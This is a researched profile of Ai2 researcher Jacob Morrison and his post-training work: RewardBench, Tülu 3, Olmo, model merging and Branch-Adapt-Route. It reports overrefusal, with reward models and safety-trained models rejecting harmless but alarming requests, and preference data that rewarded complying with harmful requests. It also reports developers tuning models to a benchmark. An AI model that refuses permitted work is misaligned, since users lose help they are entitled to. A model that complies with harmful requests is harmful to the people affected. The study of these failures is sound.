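# Jacob Morrison: research career in post-training at the Allen Institute for AI

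## Who is Jacob Morrison, and how did he come to Ai2?

Jacob Morrison is a language-model researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and a PhD student at the University of Washington. He works mostly on post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant or reasoner. He is a co-author of RewardBench, a 2024 test of models that score other models' answers. He is also a co-author of Tülu 3 and the Olmo models, which Ai2 released with their weights, data, code and recipes. He is first or joint first author of papers on combining separately trained models and on the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of building models. He also started Ai2's public policy work.

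Morrison shares his name with a musician, and his own page redirects visitors looking for that Jacob Morrison. The computer-science bibliography dblp also lists *Dupsifter* (2023), a bioinformatics tool for marking duplicates in genome sequencing data, under Jacob Morrison. It is very probably the work of a different Jacob Morrison, because its other authors, Wanding Zhou, Benjamin Johnson and Hui Shen, appear nowhere else on the list, and everything else there concerns language technology or AI law. A count of his publications from dblp should therefore exclude it.

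### What post-training is

Suppose someone types a question into a chat window, asking how long a train trip takes if it leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. A model that has only been through pretraining has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. It may well continue with a second exercise about trains, because worksheet questions on the web often come one after another. Mid-training keeps the same prediction task but switches to selected data, such as mathematics or code. The model gets better at clock arithmetic, but it still hasn't been trained to answer people.

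Post-training teaches the model this habit. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses to instructions, so it now answers the train question with a duration, though possibly a wrong one. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the question, with the better reply in each pair labeled. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Alternatively, a separate reward model can be trained on the pairs to score any reply, and its scores replace human judgment while the assistant trains. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program to check answers where that is possible. The model writes many attempts, the program compares each final answer with the correct answer of 2 hours 35 minutes, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No such program exists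 for tact or good prose, which is one reason reward models still matter.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes how Ai2 built Olmo 3 in two versions, one for following instructions and one for long reasoning. The versions share everything up to an SFT stage on reasoning examples, then branch into separate preference tuning and RLVR. Compared with DPO, RLVR added 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 on tests of complex reasoning. However, late reinforcement learning on math and code can erode what a model learned earlier about safety, because safety training has no verifiable answers of its own to practice on (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026, *Train Separately, Merge Together*). Much of Morrison's work on combining models is an attempt to avoid this problem.

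### Washington, industry and two papers on evaluation

Morrison earned a bachelor's in computer science in 2017 and a master's in computational linguistics in 2022, both at the University of Washington, according to *Jacob Morrison*, a staff-style biography on The Org, a site that publishes company charts. Noah Smith, a professor at the university who runs a natural language processing group, advised him. The group's page, Noah's ARK, lists Morrison among its former undergraduates. Morrison also mentions working with Yangfeng Ji and Jungo Kasai, and the dates suggest two separate periods. Ji was in Smith's group from 2016 to 2018, around the end of Morrison's bachelor's degree, while the papers with Kasai date from 2021 and 2022.

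He spent a few years as a software engineer at Tableau, a data-visualization company, and at Google. He also worked on "platform health" at Twitter, which The Org describes as fairness in moderation. At X, Alphabet's research arm (not the renamed Twitter), he worked on program synthesis, in which software writes code from a description of what the code should do. A second version of the profile, The Org's *Jacob Morrison*, lists him as an AI resident at X and an intern at Twitter, and adds a job as head teaching assistant for a natural language processing course at the university. It also mentions an earlier internship at Ai2, presumably the work on language and vision models there that he lists himself, so he already knew the institute when he joined it in 2023. None of these accounts gives dates for the individual jobs, and their order is uncertain.

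His first papers in the field were about whether researchers can trust automatic scores. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi, Dunagan and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic metrics for photo captions with the judgments of human raters who followed a written scoring guide. The raters judged captions mainly on precision (whether what the caption says is true of the picture) and recall (whether it covers what matters in the picture), and also on fluency, conciseness and inclusive language. They rated captions written by people substantially higher than those written by machines, especially on recall, while most automatic metrics of the time ranked the machines higher. CLIPScore, a newer metric that uses features of the image as well as the text, agreed with the human ratings better than text-only metrics did because it was more sensitive to what a caption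 left out.

An ordinary leaderboard ranks systems by a metric its organizers chose in advance, so a poor metric produces a poor ranking. As a remedy, a companion paper, *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022), proposed leaderboards that accept new metrics as well as text generators. They rank the metrics by how closely they track human judgments, and combine a few of them into a weighted sum. The team released four such leaderboards, covering machine translation, summarization and image captioning. A weighted sum of a few dissimilar metrics sometimes did much better than any existing metric alone. Most automatic metrics again overrated machine output relative to human writing, especially those that compare a text with a reference answer.

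Morrison was fourth of seven authors on the captioning paper and fifth of eight on the leaderboard paper, so they are evidence of his training more than of his own research agenda. Still, they are clearly connected to RewardBench, because a reward model is another automatic substitute for human judgment and has to be tested to see whether it gives higher scores to the answers people would prefer.

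### Predoctoral researcher, then PhD student

According to The Org, Morrison joined Ai2 in January 2023 as a "Predoctoral Young Investigator". Ai2's *Allen AI Predoctoral Young Investigators* describes a one- to three-year program that prepares people for graduate research by pairing them with mentors and having them work on papers. He joined the AllenNLP team, a small group of researchers and engineers that Ai2 set up in 2017 to work on natural language processing.

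Pradeep Dasigi and Jesse Dodge advised him, and their interests partly explain why his later work has the unusual pairing of post-training and AI's environmental impact. Dodge, a former doctoral student of Smith's, wrote his thesis on efficient and reproducible language processing. In 2022 he published measurements of the carbon intensity of AI in the cloud, with Smith and Emma Strubell among his co-authors. Smith and Strubell are also Morrison's co-authors on the 2026 energy paper. Dasigi and Dodge both co-authored Morrison's 2024 paper on merging models. Clara Na, who was Dasigi's intern in 2023, is the second author of Morrison's first energy paper, from 2025. By about the spring of 2024, Morrison was describing his recent focus as adapting models efficiently to specialized domains, building better evaluations, and measuring and reporting AI's environmental impact, which broadly matches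 what he went on to publish.

In August 2023, when he had been in the job for eight months, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded him a graduate fellowship in computer science. He says it provides the same funding as the NSF's better-known Graduate Research Fellowship. Both of his first-author papers from 2026 acknowledge funding from the NSF's graduate fellowships in computer and information science and engineering, which is consistent with his award, although the acknowledgments do not link the grant to a particular author.

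Morrison certainly became a PhD student at the University of Washington, but his start date is unclear. Dasigi, in *Mentorship*, lists him as a former predoctoral researcher who went on to the PhD, without giving a date. Morrison's own page, where the last news item is from March 2024, still describes him as a predoctoral researcher. By April 2026 he was listing the university first and Ai2 second among his affiliations. Ai2's three-year limit on predoctoral posts would have run out in January 2026, and PhD study follows the academic year, so he probably started in autumn 2024 or 2025. This is only a guess based on the predoctoral program's rules.

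His PhD adviser is also unconfirmed. Smith is the obvious candidate because he advised Morrison's earlier studies, holds posts at both institutions and is a co-author of both 2026 papers. But co-authorship does not establish supervision, and the last authors are Sewon Min of Berkeley and Ai2 on the April paper and Strubell of Carnegie Mellon on the May one. The Noah's ARK page doesn't resolve the question, because its newest entries are from 2024 and it lists Morrison only as a 2017 undergraduate. There is a small sign that he is a student on his page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Jacob Morrison*, where he posted datasets in mid-2026 for reinforcement learning on code and instruction following. Their names begin with "cse-579", which looks like a course number in computer science and engineering.

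### The people around him

Author lists are the main evidence of Morrison's place in Ai2's post-training work. No source gives him a formal title on a post-training team, and the AllenNLP page sorted its members under broad headings such as research, engineering and "Young Investigator". The first three names on RewardBench are Nathan Lambert, Valentina Pyatkin and Morrison. On Tülu 3, later the same year, they are Lambert, Morrison and Pyatkin. Hannaneh Hajishirzi comes last on both, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. RewardBench 2, from 2025, lists all four again, with Saumya Malik as first author. Morrison's Hugging Face profile also lists him in a group called "AI2 Adapt Dev". "Adaptation" is an older word for post-training, but a profile label is weak evidence.

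Lambert joined Ai2 in October 2023, nine months after Morrison. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he recounts finishing a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, moving to the company Hugging Face, and writing a blog post there on reinforcement learning from human feedback that went viral. He thinks Ai2 hired him largely because he wanted to do reinforcement-learning work that nobody there was likely to take up. In the summer of 2024 he began gathering colleagues for the large project that became Tülu 3. He won an in-house award, "The Cat Herder", for coordinating that project and Olmo 2's post-training.

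Lambert is also the main person writing publicly about the group's work. He calls Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 team efforts and writes that "I often think I get more recognition than I deserve". His farewell names very few colleagues, and Morrison is not among them. Someone who knew the work only through Lambert's writing would be unlikely to know that Morrison was the second author of Tülu 3.

Hajishirzi is a professor at the university's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering. She was also a senior research director at Ai2 and one of the leaders of the Olmo project. Morrison now belongs to both the university and Ai2.

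### The departures of 2026

Much of this group broke up in the first half of 2026. In March the Seattle technology news site GeekWire reported that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, were leaving. Later that month it reported that both were joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team, along with Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's work on models that handle images as well as text. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna were to keep their professorships at the university.

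By May, at least ten researchers had left Ai2 for Microsoft. GeekWire named six more of them: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. It called them and their colleagues the core of the Olmo effort. All six co-authored Olmo 3 with Morrison. Microsoft confirmed the hires, and Ai2 confirmed the departures.

Both employers have confirmed that Hajishirzi is at Microsoft, and GeekWire reported in March that she was keeping her professorship. Her university page, *Hannaneh Hajishirzi*, still lists her as senior research director at Ai2, but it now redirects to a newer site and seems not to have been updated. Pyatkin's present employer is unconfirmed. She is not among the ten people GeekWire named, but that list covers only moves to Microsoft and was explicitly a minimum.

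Lambert left Ai2 around the start of June. His undated farewell was online by June 2. He wanted a fresh start and said he would keep working on open models, but he did not announce a new employer. He thought fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and were falling further back. He had not managed to get a big post-training project going since Olmo 3, though he credited many others at Ai2 with great work in the spring of 2026. Morrison's papers on modular training and on energy came out that spring.

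Money explains part of the departures. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Unnamed people with knowledge of the situation told the site that Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing a general annual budget with funding by proposal, and that they expected the fund to favor practical applications over building foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund responded that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same". The accounts from Hilf and the unnamed sources are consistent, and most of the people who left were model builders.

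Smith stayed at Ai2 and leads a $152 million program, backed by the NSF and Nvidia, to build open AI models for science. Ai2 brought a new computing cluster online for the program in May. Morrison's latest confirmed affiliation is also from May, when he listed both the University of Washington and Ai2 on the energy paper. His Hugging Face profile still showed him as a member of Ai2's group in mid-2026, but this is weaker evidence because such memberships can outlast a job.

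## How did he and his colleagues test reward models?

A language model trained against a reward model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are mistaken. If a reward model tends to score confident wrong answers above hesitant right ones, training will make confident wrong answers more common. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on post-training, compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards come from a fixed environment such as a game. In post-training, the environment is replaced by a reward model, which can be wrong.

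Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of old preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that accuracy on those sets tops out at 60 to 70% because the human annotators disagreed with each other. Several newer datasets had no test portion. Ai2 released the team's alternative, RewardBench, in March 2024 and called it the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*.

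Morrison is third of the twelve authors, but the paper has no contribution statement, so his part in the work is unknown. The published version, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the Findings of the NAACL conference with the same author order.

### How one test item works

Each item in RewardBench has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" response. The chosen response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a correct fact or the absence of a bug. The reward model scores each response separately, and the item counts as correct if the chosen response scores higher. Accuracy is the share of correct items, so random scoring gets 50%.

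Take the train question again, with a departure at 14:10 and an arrival at 16:45. The chosen response says 2 hours 35 minutes and the rejected one says 2 hours 45 minutes. Suppose a reward model gives them 1.8 and 1.1 (these scores are invented). That is a win. The standard formula for training reward models, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the gap of 0.7 into a probability that a person would prefer the first response:

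$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.8-1.1)}} \approx 0.67$$

A second reward model might give the responses 5.0 and 5.2, which is a loss even though both scores are higher than the first model's. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap.

The main set has 2,985 items in four categories:

- Chat (358 items) mostly pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one.
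- Chat Hard (456) includes rejected responses that read well but answer a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) covers requests that a model should refuse, and also harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and correct math solutions with wrong ones.

The overall score also includes four older preference test sets, at half the weight of a category. The team made the chosen responses about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, since reward models often favor longer ones.

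### Scoring a model trained with DPO

Many of the models on the first leaderboard were chat models trained with DPO, which doesn't produce a separate reward model. They can still be scored, because DPO training defines a reward implicitly. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ it is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability under the reference model, the copy from which training started. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The comparison then depends on how much more likely training has made each response.

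Another invented example shows why the reference model matters. Say training moves the log-probability of the right answer from −40 to −36, and that of the wrong answer from −35 to −34. The increases are 4 and 1, so the right answer wins. But the trained model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability, so ranking by raw probabilities would give a loss. Lambert and colleagues tried leaving out the reference model for 14 DPO models, and all of them did worse, by 4.5 to 18 points. Using a similar but incorrect reference model reduced accuracy to about chance.

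### What the first version found

DPO models did well at first, but later fell in the rankings. In Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench*, three of the top five models were trained with DPO, including Ai2's own Tülu 2 70B in second place. By a later version of the paper, Tülu 2 70B was tenth among open models with 76.1. ArmoRM, a purpose-built reward model with only 8 billion parameters, led with 89.0, narrowly beating Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general chat model used as a judge, at 88.1. DPO models were especially weak on the older preference sets, where Tülu 2 70B scored 52.8 and the leading purpose-built models scored above 70.

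Some odd failures didn't show in the averages. Starling-RM-34B, the leader at launch, picked the better response in 92% of the Chat Hard items taken from an ordinary chat test, but in only 31% of those where the rejected response answered a closely related prompt instead of the one given. That is well below chance, so the model was systematically rewarding good writing on the wrong subject.

In the Safety category, some models favored refusals almost regardless of the request. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 93% on dangerous requests but only 42% on harmless requests that sounded alarming. UltraRM-13b had the opposite problem, scoring 18% on the dangerous requests and 95% on the harmless ones. A single safety score would not have distinguished these faults, which a developer would need to fix in different ways.

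### RewardBench 2

By 2025 the first version of RewardBench had become too easy for the best reward models. Many of its prompts also came from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which developers use to test finished chat models, so shared prompts may partly explain any match between a reward model's score and a chat model's score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also found signs that outside developers had been tuning their models to the original benchmark.

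Saumya Malik led the new version, released in June 2025. Morrison is fourth of its seven authors, and again there is no contribution statement.

Most items now have one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. A reward model that picks the right response in 90% of pairwise comparisons would pick it out of four only 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$). They aren't fully independent, so the actual effect is smaller, but some of the drop in scores must come from the format rather than from harder questions.

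The 1,865 prompts fall into six domains. Math, Safety and Focus (staying on topic) replace earlier categories, while Factuality, Precise Instruction Following and Ties are new. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that real users typed into chatbots, and the team checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. The labeling method depends on the domain. For instructions like "Answer without the letter u", a program checks the responses. For factual questions, two language models have to agree, and the team threw out the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed.

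Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. The Ties score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Scores fell by about 20 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, scored highest in the June 2025 version, with 77.2. Precise Instruction Following was the hardest category, with Gemini scoring 55.3 and most of the other leading models around 40.

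### Does a high score predict a better trained model?

Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, while training a language model against that reward model took the team two days on 16 GPUs. A benchmark is therefore much more useful if its scores predict the results of training. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues had listed whether benchmark scores predict those results as an unresolved question. Malik and colleagues tested this for two uses of a reward model.

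The simpler use is best-of-N selection, which requires no retraining. A language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. The team had an early-stage Tülu 3 8B model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, covering math, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. They then used 113 reward models to select among the answers. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they selected. Using a fairly weak model to write the answers helped, because stronger ones got too many of their 16 attempts right and left little to choose between.

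The second use is reinforcement learning, for which the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from the same Tülu 3 8B model after SFT. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a DPO version of it averaged 60.3.

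| Reward models used | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

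*The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.*

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but scores above about 50 barely predicted the result of PPO. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models, at 72.9, improved the language model by less than half a point. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 but had different post-training, and even that mismatch was enough to spoil the training. Yet the same reward model was the best of the 17 at best-of-16 selection.

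The original RewardBench was no better at predicting PPO results in these runs. The reward model that scored highest on it, at 89.3, led to a PPO result of only 56.4.

The paper's abstract describes the benchmark as "highly correlated with downstream performance". That is true for best-of-N but too strong for PPO. The conclusion makes a weaker claim, that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. The practical advice is to apply the recipe behind a top reward model to one's own model rather than download that reward model. Lambert was similarly careful when he told VentureBeat that users could rely on the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N and similar methods, or for filtering data. The PPO evidence is also fairly limited, as it comes from 17 runs with one starting model and only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as Tülu.

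Research from outside Ai2 mostly supports the pessimistic view that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to training results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a similar experiment, with 17 reward models, the same Tülu starting model and a related training algorithm. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated version of the first RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) covers reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The accuracy of their verdicts on RewardBench 2 and other tests was only weakly related to training results. A score that also assessed the reasoning predicted those results far better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one dataset.

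*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. It criticizes earlier work, including RewardBench 2, for measuring that quality indirectly. The criticism is a bit harsh, since math and code tasks have definite right answers, but such tasks reveal little about whether an answer suits a particular person.

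All three papers propose a new measure and report that it predicts training results better than the existing ones. Some skepticism is reasonable, because researchers tend to choose training tasks that resemble their own benchmark. The finding that general accuracy predicts little is more believable, because Ai2's own PPO runs support it. One possible reason, which Malik and colleagues take from work by Noam Razin and others, is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank answers correctly but give them all nearly the same score, which leaves the language model little to learn from.

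### Later benchmarks and current scores

Other groups have extended the RewardBench format, without Morrison as an author. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated the first version into 23 languages and added a translation task. Compared with English, scores fell by 3% on average for chat models used as judges and by more than 8% for purpose-built reward models and DPO models. LJ Miranda and Lambert, another co-author, had both worked on the original.

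In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that picking the single best response is too easy a test, because many training methods depend on the relative quality of several responses. Their benchmark has 842 instructions, each with about seven responses to rank. They measured agreement with the correct order on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Given a checklist of each instruction's requirements, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 and humans scored 0.755.

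Purpose-built reward models can't use a checklist, and none scored above 0.2. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513 without a checklist. Ai2's 70-billion-parameter reward model, which had scored 76.1 on RewardBench 2, scored 0.124. In 2024 the best purpose-built reward model was slightly ahead of the best chat model, but chat models are now clearly ahead on this kind of task.

Wen and colleagues also consider RewardBench 2 close to saturation, though they measured pairwise accuracy on instruction following, which is easier than choosing one response out of four. On the full benchmark, the top score in Malik and colleagues' revised paper is 84.1, about seven points higher than in June 2025, and newer models have probably passed it since. The work appeared at the ICLR conference as *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026).

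## What did he contribute to Ai2's methods of post-training?

Apart from his work on reward models, Morrison's modeling papers at Ai2 are about the training itself. They repeatedly address the problem that teaching a model something new tends to make it worse at something it could already do.

### Tülu 3

When Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024, developers had published little about how they post-trained the strongest models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, had publicly available post-training data. They wanted an open recipe that could match the closed ones. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, so the recipe covers only post-training, and the pretraining data stayed private.

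The recipe has four stages:

1. **Data curation.** The team gathered about 23 million prompts from public datasets and language models, and removed overlaps with its own tests. For variety, it asked a model to write math, coding and instruction-following problems from the viewpoints of some 250,000 invented people.
2. **SFT.** The base model trained on responses to about 940,000 of these prompts.
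3. **Preference tuning.** The 8B and 70B models then went through DPO on several hundred thousand pairs of responses. Some responses came from the SFT model itself and others from different models, and GPT-4o judged which were better.
4. **RLVR.** The last stage used math problems and precisely checkable instructions. The paper introduced the name RLVR.

The paper's contribution statement, which gives each author's primary role, names Morrison once, among seven people credited with "SFT model development, including training and data curation". The paper also marks him as one of seven core contributors. He isn't listed under preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so there is no documented basis for crediting him with RLVR, the project's main new method.

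Much of the SFT work was finding the right mixture of data. The team trained models specialized in math to see how high the scores could go, then adjusted the general mixture to get closer to them. It also retrained the 8B model, leaving out one source of data at a time. Without the problems written for invented people, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, dropped from 72.8 to 53.6. Leaving out the safety data barely changed the other skills, so safety training at this stage seems to have done them little harm.

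The later stages were harder on safety, as the 8B model's scores show:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

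Most of the improvement came from DPO. RLVR added little at this size but more for the 405B model, whose MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 in 75 training steps before the team ran out of computing power.

Tülu 3's 70B model averaged 76.2, ahead of Meta's post-trained version of the same base model (74.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3). The 8B model also beat Meta's version, but not Qwen 2.5 7B, which averaged 66.5. Meta's models scored higher at both sizes on a second set of tests, which the team had not looked at during development (51.3 to 47.2 at 70B). Some of Tülu 3's lead therefore probably came from tuning the recipe to the first set, although Meta may also have tuned its models to some of the second.

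Newer models beat these scores long ago, but the release has stayed useful for longer because it included the datasets, the training and evaluation code, and a copy of the model after each stage.

### Olmo and what outsiders did with it

Morrison's authorship of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 doesn't show which parts of those projects he worked on. Both are fully open, so outsiders can inspect the pretraining data as well as the post-training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reuses some of Tülu 3's prompts. Its post-training data, Dolci, includes about 260,000 preference pairs. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a language model judged half of the pairs. For the other half, Ai2 treated a large model's response as the better one and a much smaller model's response as the worse one.

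The interpretability company Goodfire used this openness to trace unwanted behavior back to training examples. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran Dolci's pairs through a model before preference tuning. They recorded which of its internal features, each corresponding roughly to a concept such as refusal, were more active on chosen responses than on rejected ones. They predicted that training would strengthen those features. After DPO, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed, and 58% for predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt.

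DPO on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the team found preference pairs that directly rewarded this. In many of them, the request was presented as fiction, the chosen response was compliant, and the rejected response was a refusal. Ai2's shortcut may be partly responsible, since it would reward compliance whenever the large model complied and the small one refused. Safety scores in the Tülu 3 table also fell at the DPO stage, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports a similar drop in safety from training on Tülu 3's preference data.

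The most reliable fix was to penalize the unwanted concept in the training reward. This restored refusals of harmful requests and kept much of DPO's improvement elsewhere. Invented web links became less common but remained above their earlier level, and the reduction in flattering replies to nonsensical physics questions was not statistically reliable.

Leon Bergen, one of the study's main authors, told Ai2 (2026) that with a reproducible pipeline "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Goodfire sells a product based on this method and Ai2 has an interest in promoting open models, but the point is sound, because nobody outside the lab could have found those pairs if the pipeline had been closed.

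Refusal may be unusually easy to trace to particular training examples. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, a study of OLMo 2 7B, removing the suspect pairs reduced a harmful behavior by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. But *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which used Olmo 3's SFT data, suggests that many behaviors don't come from a few examples, with refusal as the main exception. Brand preferences are also hard to trace. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found almost no explicit examples of them in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 data.

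### Adding a skill by merging

In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested a way to improve a finished assistant in one area, such as reading scientific papers. They trained a separate copy on that area and combined the two models' weights. Training the assistant itself on the new examples takes little compute, but it may forget other skills. Retraining on the old and new data together avoids this, but takes far more compute and requires the old data, which many developers never release.

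The method, task arithmetic, came from earlier work by Gabriel Ilharco and others, including Hajishirzi and Farhadi. Morrison's paper was the first systematic study of this family of methods for instruction tuning. The formula is

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_G + \omega\,(\theta_D - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the pretrained model's weights, $\theta_G$ for the general assistant's weights, and $\theta_D$ for the weights of a copy of the pretrained model trained only on the new skill. The difference in parentheses is the change in weights from that training, and $\omega$ sets how much of that change to add.

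In a made-up example, one weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.62 in the assistant and 0.40 in the science model. Science training lowered it by 0.10, so with $\omega = 0.25$ the merged weight is $0.62 - 0.025 = 0.595$. The same calculation applies to every weight.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B and an older Tülu dataset from which the team had removed science, some of the code, and refusals. For each method, they made five versions with different amounts of influence from the new data and picked the best. These are the results for science:

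| Method | General skills | Science | Total training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9 | 27.9 | – |
| Continued finetuning | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| Retraining | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Merging | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 |

Merging improved the science score almost as much as continued finetuning did, without losing a third of the general score, and it took about 4% as many steps as retraining. The 4% figure includes the search for the best version, which requires a new retraining run for every mixture of data but only one run for merging, because changing $\omega$ requires no training. Merging takes about 18% as many steps as a single retraining run on all the data, which would take roughly 2,630 steps.

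The continued-finetuning baseline could also have been stronger. In a side experiment, the team mixed an equal amount of general data into the science training before a different kind of merge. These models lost much less general ability and improved on science too. A developer with suitable general data could therefore avoid some of the forgetting without merging separately trained models.

The strongest evidence for merging came from safety training. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often makes it refuse harmless ones that sound alarming. When the team added science, code and safety together, the merged model complied with 93% of such harmless requests, compared with 37% for the retrained model and 16% for the one given continued finetuning. The merged model was less safe on dangerous requests, though, scoring 84.0 against the retrained model's 95.0.

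The model that combined all three skills scored 26.6 on science, slightly below the original assistant, even though a science model was part of the merge. Morrison and colleagues merged the models in pairs to find out why. Merging only the code and safety models lowered the science score to 18.8, so those two sets of changes were probably interfering with it. They also cautioned that they had not tested models trained with reinforcement learning, which was about to become a standard part of Ai2's post-training.

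### Branch-Adapt-Route

Morrison returned to the problem in April 2026 with *Train Separately, Merge Together*, which lists him and Sanjay Adhikesaven of Berkeley as equal contributors. Their method, Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), keeps separately trained parts side by side in a mixture-of-experts model, so most of the new weights don't have to be averaged.

Two earlier methods did something similar for pretraining. Branch-Train-MiX, from 2024, trains complete copies of a model on different subjects, then combines them into a mixture of experts. FlexOlmo, a 2025 project that Morrison co-authored, keeps the original model as one of the experts and freezes all the layers the experts share, which keeps the experts from diverging. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing all the shared layers didn't work for post-training.

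Each layer of a standard language model has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. BAR makes several versions of the feed-forward block and shares the rest. The team started with a 7B chat model built on OLMo 2 and added math, code, tool use and safety.

**Expert training.** Each new expert trains alongside a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward blocks, called the anchor. The math and code experts go through mid-training, SFT and RLVR, while the tool-use and safety experts need only SFT. More of the shared layers become trainable at each stage:

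- In mid-training they all stay frozen. This stage mostly adds knowledge, which the feed-forward blocks can absorb by themselves.
- In SFT the input embeddings and the output layer become trainable, because the model may have to learn new tokens, such as those that mark a call to a tool. With these layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own subject. With them trainable, it scored 46.4.
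- In RLVR all the shared layers become trainable, including attention, because reinforcement learning changes behavior more broadly. When the team froze them, the math expert's reward stayed flat.

The SFT data for every expert also includes general examples, much as the 2024 side experiment did. Without them, the math expert's chat score was 15.7 instead of 40.9.

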